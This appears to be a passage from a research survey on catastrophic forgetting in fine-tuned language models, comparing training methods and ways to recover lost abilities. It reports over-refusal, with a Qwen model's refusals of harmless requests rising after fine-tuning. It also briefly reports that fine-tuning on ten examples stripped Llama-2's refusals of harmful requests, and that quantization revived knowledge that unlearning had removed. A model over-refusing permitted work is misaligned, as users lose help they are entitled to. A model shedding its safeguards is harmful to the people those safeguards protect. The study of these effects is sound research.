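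## Do the size and rank of an update predict how much is forgotten?

If old knowledge survives because updates are small or low-rank, an update's size or rank should predict how much the model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the broadest test of this in *RL's Razor*. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and looked for one measurement that predicted forgetting under both.

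Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools, then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with much more forgetting, especially after training on mathematics.

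Comparing many possible predictors takes far more training runs than is practical with a language model, so the comparison used a small image network with about half a million weights. The network was pretrained on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned only to tell even digits from odd ones. It still answered with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Forgetting was measured as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

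The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains. The last column gives √(1 − R²), the typical remaining error as a share of the original spread.

| Measurement | R² | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 | 20% |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 | 26% |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 | 45% |
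| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 | 65% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 | 65% |
| Output change, L2 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 | 67% |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 | 69% |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 | 81% |

Forward KL is the average of log(π₀/π) over answers drawn from π₀, where π₀ is the original model's distribution over answers and π is the fine-tuned model's. It is large when fine-tuning has made answers that the original model often gave very unlikely. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions.

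Rank has no entry because every algorithm produced full-rank updates, so rank cannot explain differences in forgetting. A finer measure, such as stable rank, might have varied between runs, so this result rules out only exact rank as a predictor.

In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, so the standard deviation of forgetting around the fit was still 54% of its original value. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They report that no measure of weight change tracked forgetting consistently in their experiments, but the figures comparing the predictors come only from the image network.

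### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Many different output distributions can solve the parity task equally well. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original network gives 18% probability to each even answer and 2% to each odd one, so it is right 90% of the time. Here are two ways to be right 99% of the time:

| Network | Answer 0 | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | Forward KL from the original |
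|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0 |
| Spreads its answers | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| Almost always answers 0 | 95% | 1% | 0.2% | 2.0 |

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers sampled from the current model. At the start, the five even answers come up equally often and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour 0 over the others. Supervised training is off-policy when its answers come from elsewhere. If the label for every even picture is "0", training pushes the network towards the distant solution, even though that solution is no more accurate.

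Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this. Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the fully correct distribution closest to that model in reverse KL. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training, which they used, converges to the closest fully correct distribution that the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL predicted forgetting better, although the two predicted it almost equally well in the image network.

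If closeness in KL is what protects old abilities, supervised training should protect them as well as reinforcement learning does when its labels are close to the model's own answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct distribution nearest to the original network's output for each picture and drew the labels from it. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Two arbitrary ways of labelling the pictures gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the results fell on the same curve when plotted against KL. Supervised training on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depended on which answers the network learned to give, and reinforcement learning was only one way to find answers that limit it.

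Unlike ordinary supervised training, reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of this from that of on-policy sampling on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that learned only from correct samples behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that the advantage comes from on-policy sampling.

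### Well-tuned supervised training forgets less

That advantage may be smaller than it appeared in the original comparison. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions. They compared ordinary supervised training with self-distillation, an on-policy method. The model attempts each question, and a slowly updated copy of it that is given a worked answer guides the attempt token by token.

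Joshi and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in the average score on nine older abilities. These are the results, in percentage points.

| New task | Gain, supervised | Forgotten, supervised | Gain, self-distillation | Forgotten, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
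| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Choosing the chemistry settings for supervised training by new-task accuracy alone would have raised that accuracy by another 2.2 points, but increased forgetting by 7.1 points. An earlier study had found severe forgetting on Llama-3.1-8B, but a supervised run with retuned settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

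On-policy training kept a clear advantage on the bar exam. With forgetting limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised training gained 7.3. So tuning seems to account for much, but not all, of the reported difference between the methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate, but their supervised language-model runs went no lower than 0.00001, and lower rates might have given a better trade-off. This weakens their case that supervised training must cause more forgetting. Their case that KL divergence predicts forgetting is less affected, because Joshi and colleagues compared accuracies, not KL divergences. A supervised model trained at a low learning rate may forget little because its outputs have changed less.

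### Lower learning rates usually preserve more

Comparing runs of a single method tests the effect of size more fairly, since the updates are more likely to point in similar directions. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion weights to calculate medical scores from patient notes. Lowering the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000001 raised the average score on instruction following, school mathematics and code from 38.1% to 69.2%, while accuracy on the medical task fell only from 55.8% to 53.4%.

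Models can forget much more when they have to learn new facts. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained models on the biographies of 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on questions about these authors, then the average change on four general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old abilities | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, old abilities |
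|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Penalty on distance | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√(training loss), up to a cap. At a loss of 4, for example, the rate is half what it is at a loss of 1. Training therefore starts slowly, while the model is still far from fitting the new data, and speeds up as the loss falls.

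Prashant and colleagues derive FINCH's rule, which keeps the learning rate times √(loss) constant, from a proof about plain gradient descent. The size of the gradient is at most a constant times √(loss), so that product is the main term in their limit on how much one step can raise the old loss. The proof doesn't transfer directly to the experiments, which used AdamW, because Adam-type optimisers largely divide out the size of the gradient. Prashant and colleagues also chose the other methods' settings by new-task accuracy alone, so better tuning might narrow FINCH's lead.

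The low-rate runs may also have stopped too early. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish, stopping every run at the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting but took more steps. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

### A lower rate changes more than the distance

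*Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of models that retrieve web pages from memory, offers some support for the idea that low learning rates reduce forgetting by keeping the weights closer to where they started. It varied the batch size and compared how much earlier learning survived once the learning rates of all the steps had added up to the same total. The surviving share was nearly constant, between 67% and 72% in a model with 0.6 billion weights. Each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, so this result would be expected if forgetting depends on how far the weights move. But because steps can cancel, the total is closer to the length of the path the weights took than to the distance between its ends.

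Joshi and colleagues wanted a warning sign that would let developers stop a harmful run early, so they tracked absolute and relative weight changes using three norms. None of these measures noticeably separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't.

In these experiments, the learning rate was a better predictor of forgetting than the distance the weights moved. One possible reason is that the runs with low learning rates often used smaller batches too. Halving both the learning rate and the batch size doubles the number of steps in each pass through the data. If the steps have random signs, the distance then falls by only 29%.

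The learning rate also affects what kind of solution training finds. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights on chat data. At the same training loss, models trained with higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Their internal representations had also rotated further from the originals, and most of the difference arose early in training.

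Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single steps. Doubling a step roughly doubles how far the representations rotate but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, because the loss curves upwards. Suppose a step of size s improves the loss by s − s²/2 and rotates the representations by s. A step of 0.1 then rotates them by 1.05 units for each unit of improvement, while a step of 1 rotates them by 2. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less rotation. So even learning-rate experiments don't isolate the size of the update, because a lower rate can also change its direction.

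### Muon moves the weights further

Changing the optimiser can make a larger difference to how far the weights move. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Muon averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and then makes all its singular values roughly equal, so each step moves the weights about equally far in every singular direction.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) compares Muon and Adam for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with an Adam-type optimiser. The paper tests two versions of Muon, the second of which equalises the singular values of its updates more precisely. With full fine-tuning on mathematics and code, Muon's cosine distance from the pretrained weights was 5.6 to 7.4 times Adam's. Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the displacement, so the L2 distance was only 2.4 to 2.7 times as large.

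The table gives the distance relative to Adam after training on mathematics, and the percentage-point drop in average accuracy on five tests of common sense and science. The distances for full fine-tuning can't be compared with those for LoRA because they have separate baselines.

| Method | L2 distance, full | Forgotten, full | L2 distance, LoRA | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 5.8 |
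| Muon | 2.37 | 8.1 | 0.83 | 6.6 |
| Muon, more precise version | 2.71 | 9.4 | 0.91 | 7.1 |

In full fine-tuning, Muon moved the weights further than Adam and forgot more, as the size explanation predicts. Muon also learned the mathematics less well, so learning more doesn't explain its extra forgetting. But if forgetting grew with the square of the distance, Muon would have forgotten 5.6 to 7.3 times as much as Adam, and the actual ratio was 1.2 to 1.4. This test is imprecise because accuracy needn't follow the loss closely, but it still shows that distance alone is a poor predictor of the amount forgotten. With LoRA, distance doesn't predict the order either, because both versions of Muon moved the weights less than Adam and forgot more.

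Rank did not reliably predict forgetting either, because its effect depended on the optimiser. Qu and colleagues varied the rank of the adapters at a fixed learning rate. With Adam, forgetting rose steadily as the rank went up. With Muon, it fell at first, came close to Adam's level at ranks of 32 to 64, and then rose quickly.

### Penalising distance in weights or in outputs

Developers can limit the size of an update by adding a penalty, μ‖θ − θ₀‖², to the training loss, where θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the pretrained weights and μ sets the penalty's strength. In Prashant and colleagues' experiments, this penalty reduced forgetting by 44% in Qwen and 29% in Llama, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new facts. This is some of the better evidence that the size of an update affects forgetting, because the training data and the amount learned stayed nearly the same.

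Lin and colleagues found that the penalty helped much less on the medical task. At the higher learning rate, it raised the general score only from 38.1% to 39.5%, whereas simply using the lower rate gave 69.2%. A stronger penalty might have preserved more, but the model would probably have learned less.

Marek and colleagues instead penalised changes in the model's outputs. They added the KL divergence from the original model, measured on text resembling its pretraining data, to the fine-tuning loss. This almost eliminated forgetting when they taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights and when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The penalty worked equally well on text that the original model generated from only the marker that opens a document.

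An output penalty lets the weights move a long way as long as the old predictions stay the same. It also has information that a weight penalty lacks, because the old-style text shows what the model should keep. The output penalty's success and the weight penalty's limited effect therefore don't show how much the size of an update matters.

### When the norm is a useful guide

The second-order formula for KL may explain why an update's size predicts forgetting in some comparisons but not in others. It multiplies the square of the size by the model's sensitivity in the direction of the update. Suppose one method makes updates of length 1, 2 and 3 in a direction with a sensitivity of 1, so the KL shifts are proportional to 1, 4 and 9. A second method makes updates of the same lengths in a direction 16 times as sensitive, so its shifts are proportional to 16, 64 and 144. Length ranks the runs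 correctly within each method but not always between methods, because the first method's longest update produces a smaller shift (9) than the second method's shortest (16).

Real training methods can differ by more than this, as Shiromani found by measuring leverage for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues pooled updates from both methods, which makes it hard for any plain norm to predict forgetting.

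Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make models more fragile, and the learning rate may be part of the reason. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a step along a direction of curvature λ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows and training becomes unstable, so a high learning rate keeps the model out of sharply curved regions. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the rate late in pretraining lets the model enter such regions, where fine-tuning does more harm. They acknowledge that nobody has proved this for language models, which train with more complicated optimisers. Consistent with this argument, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that higher peak learning rates in pretraining, and a shorter period of lowering them, improved the later trade-off between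 learning and forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse.

However, one result in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is hard to reconcile with the second-order account. The Fisher-weighted measure gives more weight to changes that strongly affect the old task's outputs, yet it had the same R² as the spectral norm. It may not have included how changes to different weights combine, since researchers usually keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix because the full matrix for half a million weights would have more than 250 billion entries. Some of the updates may also have been too large for the second-order approximation to be accurate. Sensitivity to direction can explain why plain norms fail, but this attempt to account for it left most of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

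It is also unclear why KL on the new task should predict damage to old ones. A model could change its answers about chemistry without changing its answers about history. In the image network, training steps that shifted the parity outputs more also tended to point more in the direction that worsens performance on the clothing task. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

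Neither benchmark accuracy nor KL can show whether a model has lost knowledge or just fails to use it. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, most of the drop came from tasks that required a written answer, such as code, mathematics and following instructions. Multiple-choice scores, including those for general knowledge, stayed comparatively stable. Some of the forgetting may therefore have been a failure to produce usable answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the original and fine-tuned models represented Wikipedia paragraphs internally, using a score that is 1 for identical representations. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. But a model can represent a paragraph differently and still know the facts in it.

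## Can lost abilities be brought back after fine-tuning?

If a small update leaves old knowledge in place, a modest intervention should bring back abilities the model seems to have lost. Researchers have tried to do this by undoing part of the update or by retraining briefly on old material.

Anyone who has the pretrained weights W₀ can restore every old ability by subtracting the whole update Δ from the fine-tuned weights W, since W − Δ = W₀. This would work even if the update had erased all of the model's old knowledge, so it can't show whether the knowledge survived. It also removes whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. Recovery is informative when the old ability returns and the new one stays, because a single set of weights then holds both.

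### Going part of the way back

Interpolation keeps only a fraction λ of the update:

W = W₀ + λΔ

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.020 to 0.024, setting λ = 0.5 puts it at 0.022 and moves every other weight halfway back to its original value too. This halves the norm of the update but leaves its rank, energy rank and stable rank unchanged, so interpolation tests the effect of the update's size, not its rank.

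The second-order formula for damage suggests why moving the fine-tuned weights partway back toward the pretrained weights might help. Suppose the pretrained weights are at a minimum of the old loss, the fine-tuned weights are at a minimum of the new loss, and both losses are quadratic along the line between them. At a fraction λ of the way from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights, the model has λ² of the full damage and 1 − (1 − λ)² of the full improvement on the new task. Moving back from λ = 1 to λ = 0.7 therefore removes 51% of the damage and loses only 9% of the improvement.

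The method became popular through work on image models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings and other unusual pictures of the same kinds of object. Even training only the output layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on the unusual pictures from 73.3% to 71.8%. Their method, WiSE-FT, interpolates between the original and fine-tuned weights. On six further tests with unfamiliar images, an equal mix of the two (λ = 0.5) was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fully fine-tuned model, and it lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task by at most 0.3 points.

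It is a little surprising that averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works, because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network no better than a random one. Here the fine-tuned network starts from the original, and accuracy stays high for weighted averages of the two. But these tests use the same task on different pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about recovering unrelated knowledge.

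Interpolation has restored variety as well as accuracy in language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) interpolated checkpoints of Gemma-2-2B after supervised training on reasoning, to combine the varied answers of early checkpoints with the more reliable first answers of later ones. The interpolated model was more likely to solve competition problems when it had several attempts.

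Huang and colleagues interpolated between the original and fine-tuned weights of many models in *PEFT-Arena*. They found that supervised fine-tuning often overshoots, so that a model partway along this path balances old and new abilities better than the final model. The table shows this for Qwen2.5-7B after orthogonal fine-tuning on mathematics. For this model, they scaled the strength of the trained rotations, which is roughly proportional to the square of the distance moved. The second column therefore gives the approximate share of the distance.

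| Rotation strength | Share of the distance | Mathematics | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0% | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 45.8% | 48.6% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 47.4% | 45.3% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| 1 (after training) | 100% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

At 71% of the distance, the model kept 97% of its improvement in mathematics and recovered almost all of its lost general ability. This is better than the quadratic example predicts. But the differences between neighbouring rows are probably mostly noise, because two of the three mathematics tests are small sets of competition problems.

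Scaling the same model's weight update directly gave mathematics and general scores that both stayed near 44% for every λ from 0.1 to 0.9. This is puzzling because λ = 0 must give the original 35.3% and 47.0%, so nearly all of the change would have to happen between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. Huang and colleagues take the result as a reason to scale the rotations instead, but it may also point to a problem with that comparison.

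Shrinking a rank-8 LoRA model's update separately in each layer, to match the layer that had changed least, raised its general score from 39.2% to 43.1%, which recovered half of the loss from fine-tuning. Its score in mathematics, the new ability, also rose, from 42.5% to 44.9%.

Huang and colleagues found that the interpolated models had a better trade-off between mathematics and general ability than checkpoints saved during training, so stopping the training early would not have given the same result. Long reinforcement learning runs could also overshoot. After 500 steps with LoRA, going back to λ = 0.3 raised the general score from 43.3% to 48.1%, and the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts from 73.8% to 75.3%. Huang and colleagues picked the best λ using the same scores they reported, so these gains are probably somewhat too high.

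Some of what returns may be the model's way of answering questions rather than its knowledge. The general score includes a test of factual questions, on which Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.4% before any training. After LoRA training on mathematics, it scored 16.7% at rank 8, 3.8% at rank 16 and 13.8% at rank 32. A change in how the model phrases its answers seems more likely than a loss of most of its facts at rank 16 but far fewer at rank 32.

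### Keeping only the strong directions

Interpolation shrinks every direction of the update equally. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) instead try to separate the directions that carry the new task from those that only do damage. Their method, DG-Hard, assumes that each update is the sum of a low-rank signal and random noise that built up over many training steps. It keeps the singular values above a threshold, removes the rest, and adds the resulting update to the pretrained weights. It needs no data or further training.

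DG-Hard's threshold comes from random-matrix theory. In a large n × n matrix of independent noise with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is about 2σ√n and the median is about 0.81σ√n. If most directions of the update are noise, its median singular value therefore gives an estimate of σ. The best cut-off for recovering a low-rank signal is slightly above the largest noise singular value, at 2.31σ√n, or 2.858 times the median. For example, if the median is 0.10, the singular values of pure noise would reach about 0.25, and DG-Hard deletes components with singular values below 0.286.

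Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks, then tested the 14 fine-tuned models on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores and raised 55 by at least 3 points each. They measured how much of each loss a repair recovered, how much of each gain on the other benchmarks it kept, and how much of the new-task score remained.

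| Method | Losses recovered | Side benefits kept | New-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Interpolation (WiSE-FT) | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

FAPM, an earlier method, resets about 90% of the updated weights to their pretrained values. It recovers the most lost ability but keeps the least of what fine-tuning added, so a high recovery figure means little by itself. DG-Hard's advantage over interpolation is mainly in the side benefits, since the difference in recovered losses is within the reported error. The advantage also depends on the model. DG-Hard had the better balance on six of the seven Qwen tasks, while interpolation had it on four of the seven Llama tasks and tied on two.

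The 97% figure is a share of the final score, not of the improvement. If a model scored 70% before fine-tuning and 80% after it, keeping 97.3% of the final score would leave it at 77.8%, a loss of over a fifth of what it gained. Undoing the whole update would return the model to 70%, which is still 87.5% of the final score.

The most striking recovery followed medical training, which cut Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard recovered 87.6% of that loss and interpolation 92.3%, raising the score to about 82% and 86% respectively. Deleting part of an update could not bring back arithmetic the model had really lost, unless so little of the update remained that the repair nearly restored the original model. Qwen3.5-4B normally reasons at length before answering, so the training may mainly have stopped it from doing that.

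DG-Hard also partly reversed changes in how often the models refused requests. After training on a common-sense task, Llama refused 75.5% of harmful requests, down from 88.0%, and DG-Hard raised the rate to 84.0%. In a Qwen model, refusals of harmless requests had risen from 2.8% to 15.6%, and DG-Hard lowered them to 4.0%.

These results are consistent with the weak directions causing much of the damage, but they don't establish it. The weak directions usually hold most of an update's energy, so deleting them also makes the update much smaller, and interpolation shows that a smaller update helps. Comparing the method with an interpolated update of the same norm would separate the two effects. The weak directions can also contain useful information. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method deletes them regardless of what they contain, which could be a serious problem for a model that has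 learned many separate facts.

### Removing only the strongest direction

Palit and colleagues removed almost the opposite part of the update, and this also worked. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, then deleted the strongest direction from each matrix's update. In one run, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and in the other they were the manufacturers of real products. The old facts were ones the model already knew, and before fine-tuning it recalled 87% of them under the test conditions.

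| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the cut | New facts recalled | New facts after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The deleted direction held about 15% of the update's energy, so the cut reduced its norm by only about 8%. Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same norm had no effect on the old facts. Direction clearly mattered here much more than size. (Shrinking LoRA's intruder dimensions, which also reduced forgetting, is a related intervention.)

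The cut also removed many of the new product facts, so Palit and colleagues compared each repaired model with an earlier checkpoint that knew as many of them. When both knew 66% of the new facts, the repaired model recalled 79% of the old facts and the checkpoint recalled 72%. Going back to that checkpoint would therefore have recovered 17 of the 24 points that the cut recovered at step 400. The repaired model had a larger advantage when both knew 34% of the new facts, recalling 88% of the old facts compared with the checkpoint's 73%.

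Their explanation is that training on many similar new facts shifts the model's internal states in a common direction, which favours the new answers whatever the question. Suppose a model scores the right old answer, Paris, at 8, another old answer, Rome, at 5, and a new answer, Leeds, at 3. A shift that adds 6 to every new answer raises Leeds to 9, so the model now outputs Leeds. But Paris still scores higher than Rome, which means the model still has the information that distinguishes them. In a small transformer trained from scratch, recall of the old facts fell to 12% at its lowest point, yet for 86% of them the right answer still ranked first among the old answers.

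A second kind of damage builds up more slowly, as each old fact moves in its own direction. Removing the common shift doesn't reverse this. In Palit and colleagues' simplest model, a two-layer memory, the typical size of these movements is proportional to the update's Frobenius norm divided by √d, where d is the width of the layer. The same relationship holds in the linear memory. The size of an update may therefore be a better guide to lasting erosion than to the sudden early drop, which comes largely from one strong direction.

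DG-Hard keeps the direction that Palit and colleagues delete, so neither the strong nor the weak part of an update can always be the cause of the damage. The experiments also differ in what the models learned. Palit and colleagues taught their models facts whose answers all pushed the model the same way, while Abro and Tahir mostly trained theirs to answer short questions and tested broader skills.

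### Rounding as an accidental undo

Developers often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. This rounding, called quantization, can accidentally undo an update. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this in models after unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular text. With unlearning methods also designed to protect other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

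With N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is the largest weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change remains. 4-bit rounding doesn't remove the whole update, because even a small change, such as from 12 to 13, can move a weight across a rounding boundary.

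The table gives results for the *Harry Potter* novels. The score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Then trained to forget them | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained to forget at a higher learning rate, in selected parts | 16.6 | not reported | 16.4 |
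| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row rules out the idea that rounding makes any model better at reciting the novels. The row above it supports the size explanation, since larger weight changes survived rounding and the text didn't return.

But this is close to the trivial case of λ = 0. Rounding gives the model nearly the same weights as a rounded copy of the original, and the original stored the novels. Its score on questions about related material that it was supposed to keep also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the rounded original's 50.5. The experiment shows that most of the weight changes were small compared with the rounding gap, but not that the full-precision model still stored the novels.

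### Brief retraining

Retraining avoids this problem because it doesn't use W₀. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, retraining restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

The timing supports their interpretation. Ordinary accuracy collapsed over the first 150 steps, but accuracy on held-out old questions after retraining stayed near 100% during that period. It then fell to 96% over the rest of the 62,500-step run. The sudden drop was therefore almost all recoverable, but the slow decline may have been a real loss.

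The same experiment shows that undoing part of an update can miss knowledge that is still there, so a failure to recover it this way is weak evidence that it has gone. Zheng and colleagues subtracted various fractions of the early part of the update from later checkpoints. While accuracy on the new questions stayed above 99%, accuracy on the old ones reached at most 22.6%. It rose to 30.8% when they accepted 95.8% on the new questions. But when they mixed a fifth of the old data into the training, the model scored 76.9% on the old questions and 99.9% on the new ones. Weights that handle both tasks well therefore exist, but subtracting part of the update didn't reach them.

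Palit and colleagues' two-layer memory suggests why practising some old facts helps with recall of others. When every batch included 16 of the 128 old facts, recall of the rest fell no lower than 50%, compared with 17% without practice, because the practised facts counteracted a shift that all the old facts shared. By the end of training, the benefit was much smaller, with recall at 62% instead of 54%. Practising one fact did little to stop the separate erosion of another.

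Retraining can teach the material again, so the test needs a control model that never learned the material but is otherwise as similar as possible. Both models get the same retraining, and a higher score for the model that once knew the material is evidence that it retained something. Suppose a model that has forgotten a skill reaches 80% after 100 steps. If the control reaches 10% on the same data, most of the skill was still there, but if it reaches 75%, the model mostly learned the skill again.

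Testing on held-out biographies largely removes the need for a control model because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a model that had never been trained on them would score close to zero. Tests of recovered skills still need the control, because training on half of a set of algebra problems also improves performance on the other half, even in a model that had never learned algebra.

Another of their experiments shows most clearly why a control is needed. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey any instruction, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to 0%. Ten passes over just ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. It looks as if the model had kept its ability to refuse, but a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. A model that refused every request, harmless or not, would also get a perfect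 score on this test.

Recovery is harder to explain as relearning when the model sees no old examples. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight different tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on later ones, which didn't include the earlier tasks' data. The later tasks may still have taught some of the same skills or answer formats.

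## When does training overwrite old knowledge?

Most of the recoveries described so far followed short training runs or small weight updates. Longer training on much more data can change the weights so much that a small update no longer explains why the model keeps any old knowledge.

### How forgetting grows with training

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for 260 steps on either instructions or recent news articles, using LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256. Forgetting was the model's loss when predicting, on Wikipedia text, the tokens that the original model would have chosen. This forgetting, F, rose in a straight line as the loss on the new data, L, fell:

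F = s − cL

Lowering the new loss by 0.1 raised forgetting by about 0.17 for the instructions (slope c = 1.73) and 0.11 for the news (c = 1.06). The line explained about 95% of the variation for the instructions and 97% for the news.

Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of steps, N:

F = K − C[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are fitted constants. More parameters or more steps shrink the bracket, so forgetting rises more and more slowly towards the ceiling K. But this formula explained at most 1.5 percentage points more of the variation than the straight line did. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how well it had learned the new data, and much less on whether it had done so with a large adapter or many training steps.

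Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters can't avoid forgetting. This applies to runs that share a training recipe. Later experiments with a different learning rate or optimiser showed less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

A side result shows that gains on some benchmark questions can hide losses on others. After 200 training steps on the instructions, accuracy on ARC-Challenge had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions.

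Bethune, Grangier and colleagues extended this work to full fine-tuning and to models of different sizes in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on web text. They then fine-tuned each on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of 12 sources, such as scientific papers or company emails. In some runs they mixed in a small share, p, of pretraining text. They measured each model at the point where it best predicted unseen text from the new source. Across 1,500 runs, the loss on pretraining text closely followed

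L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

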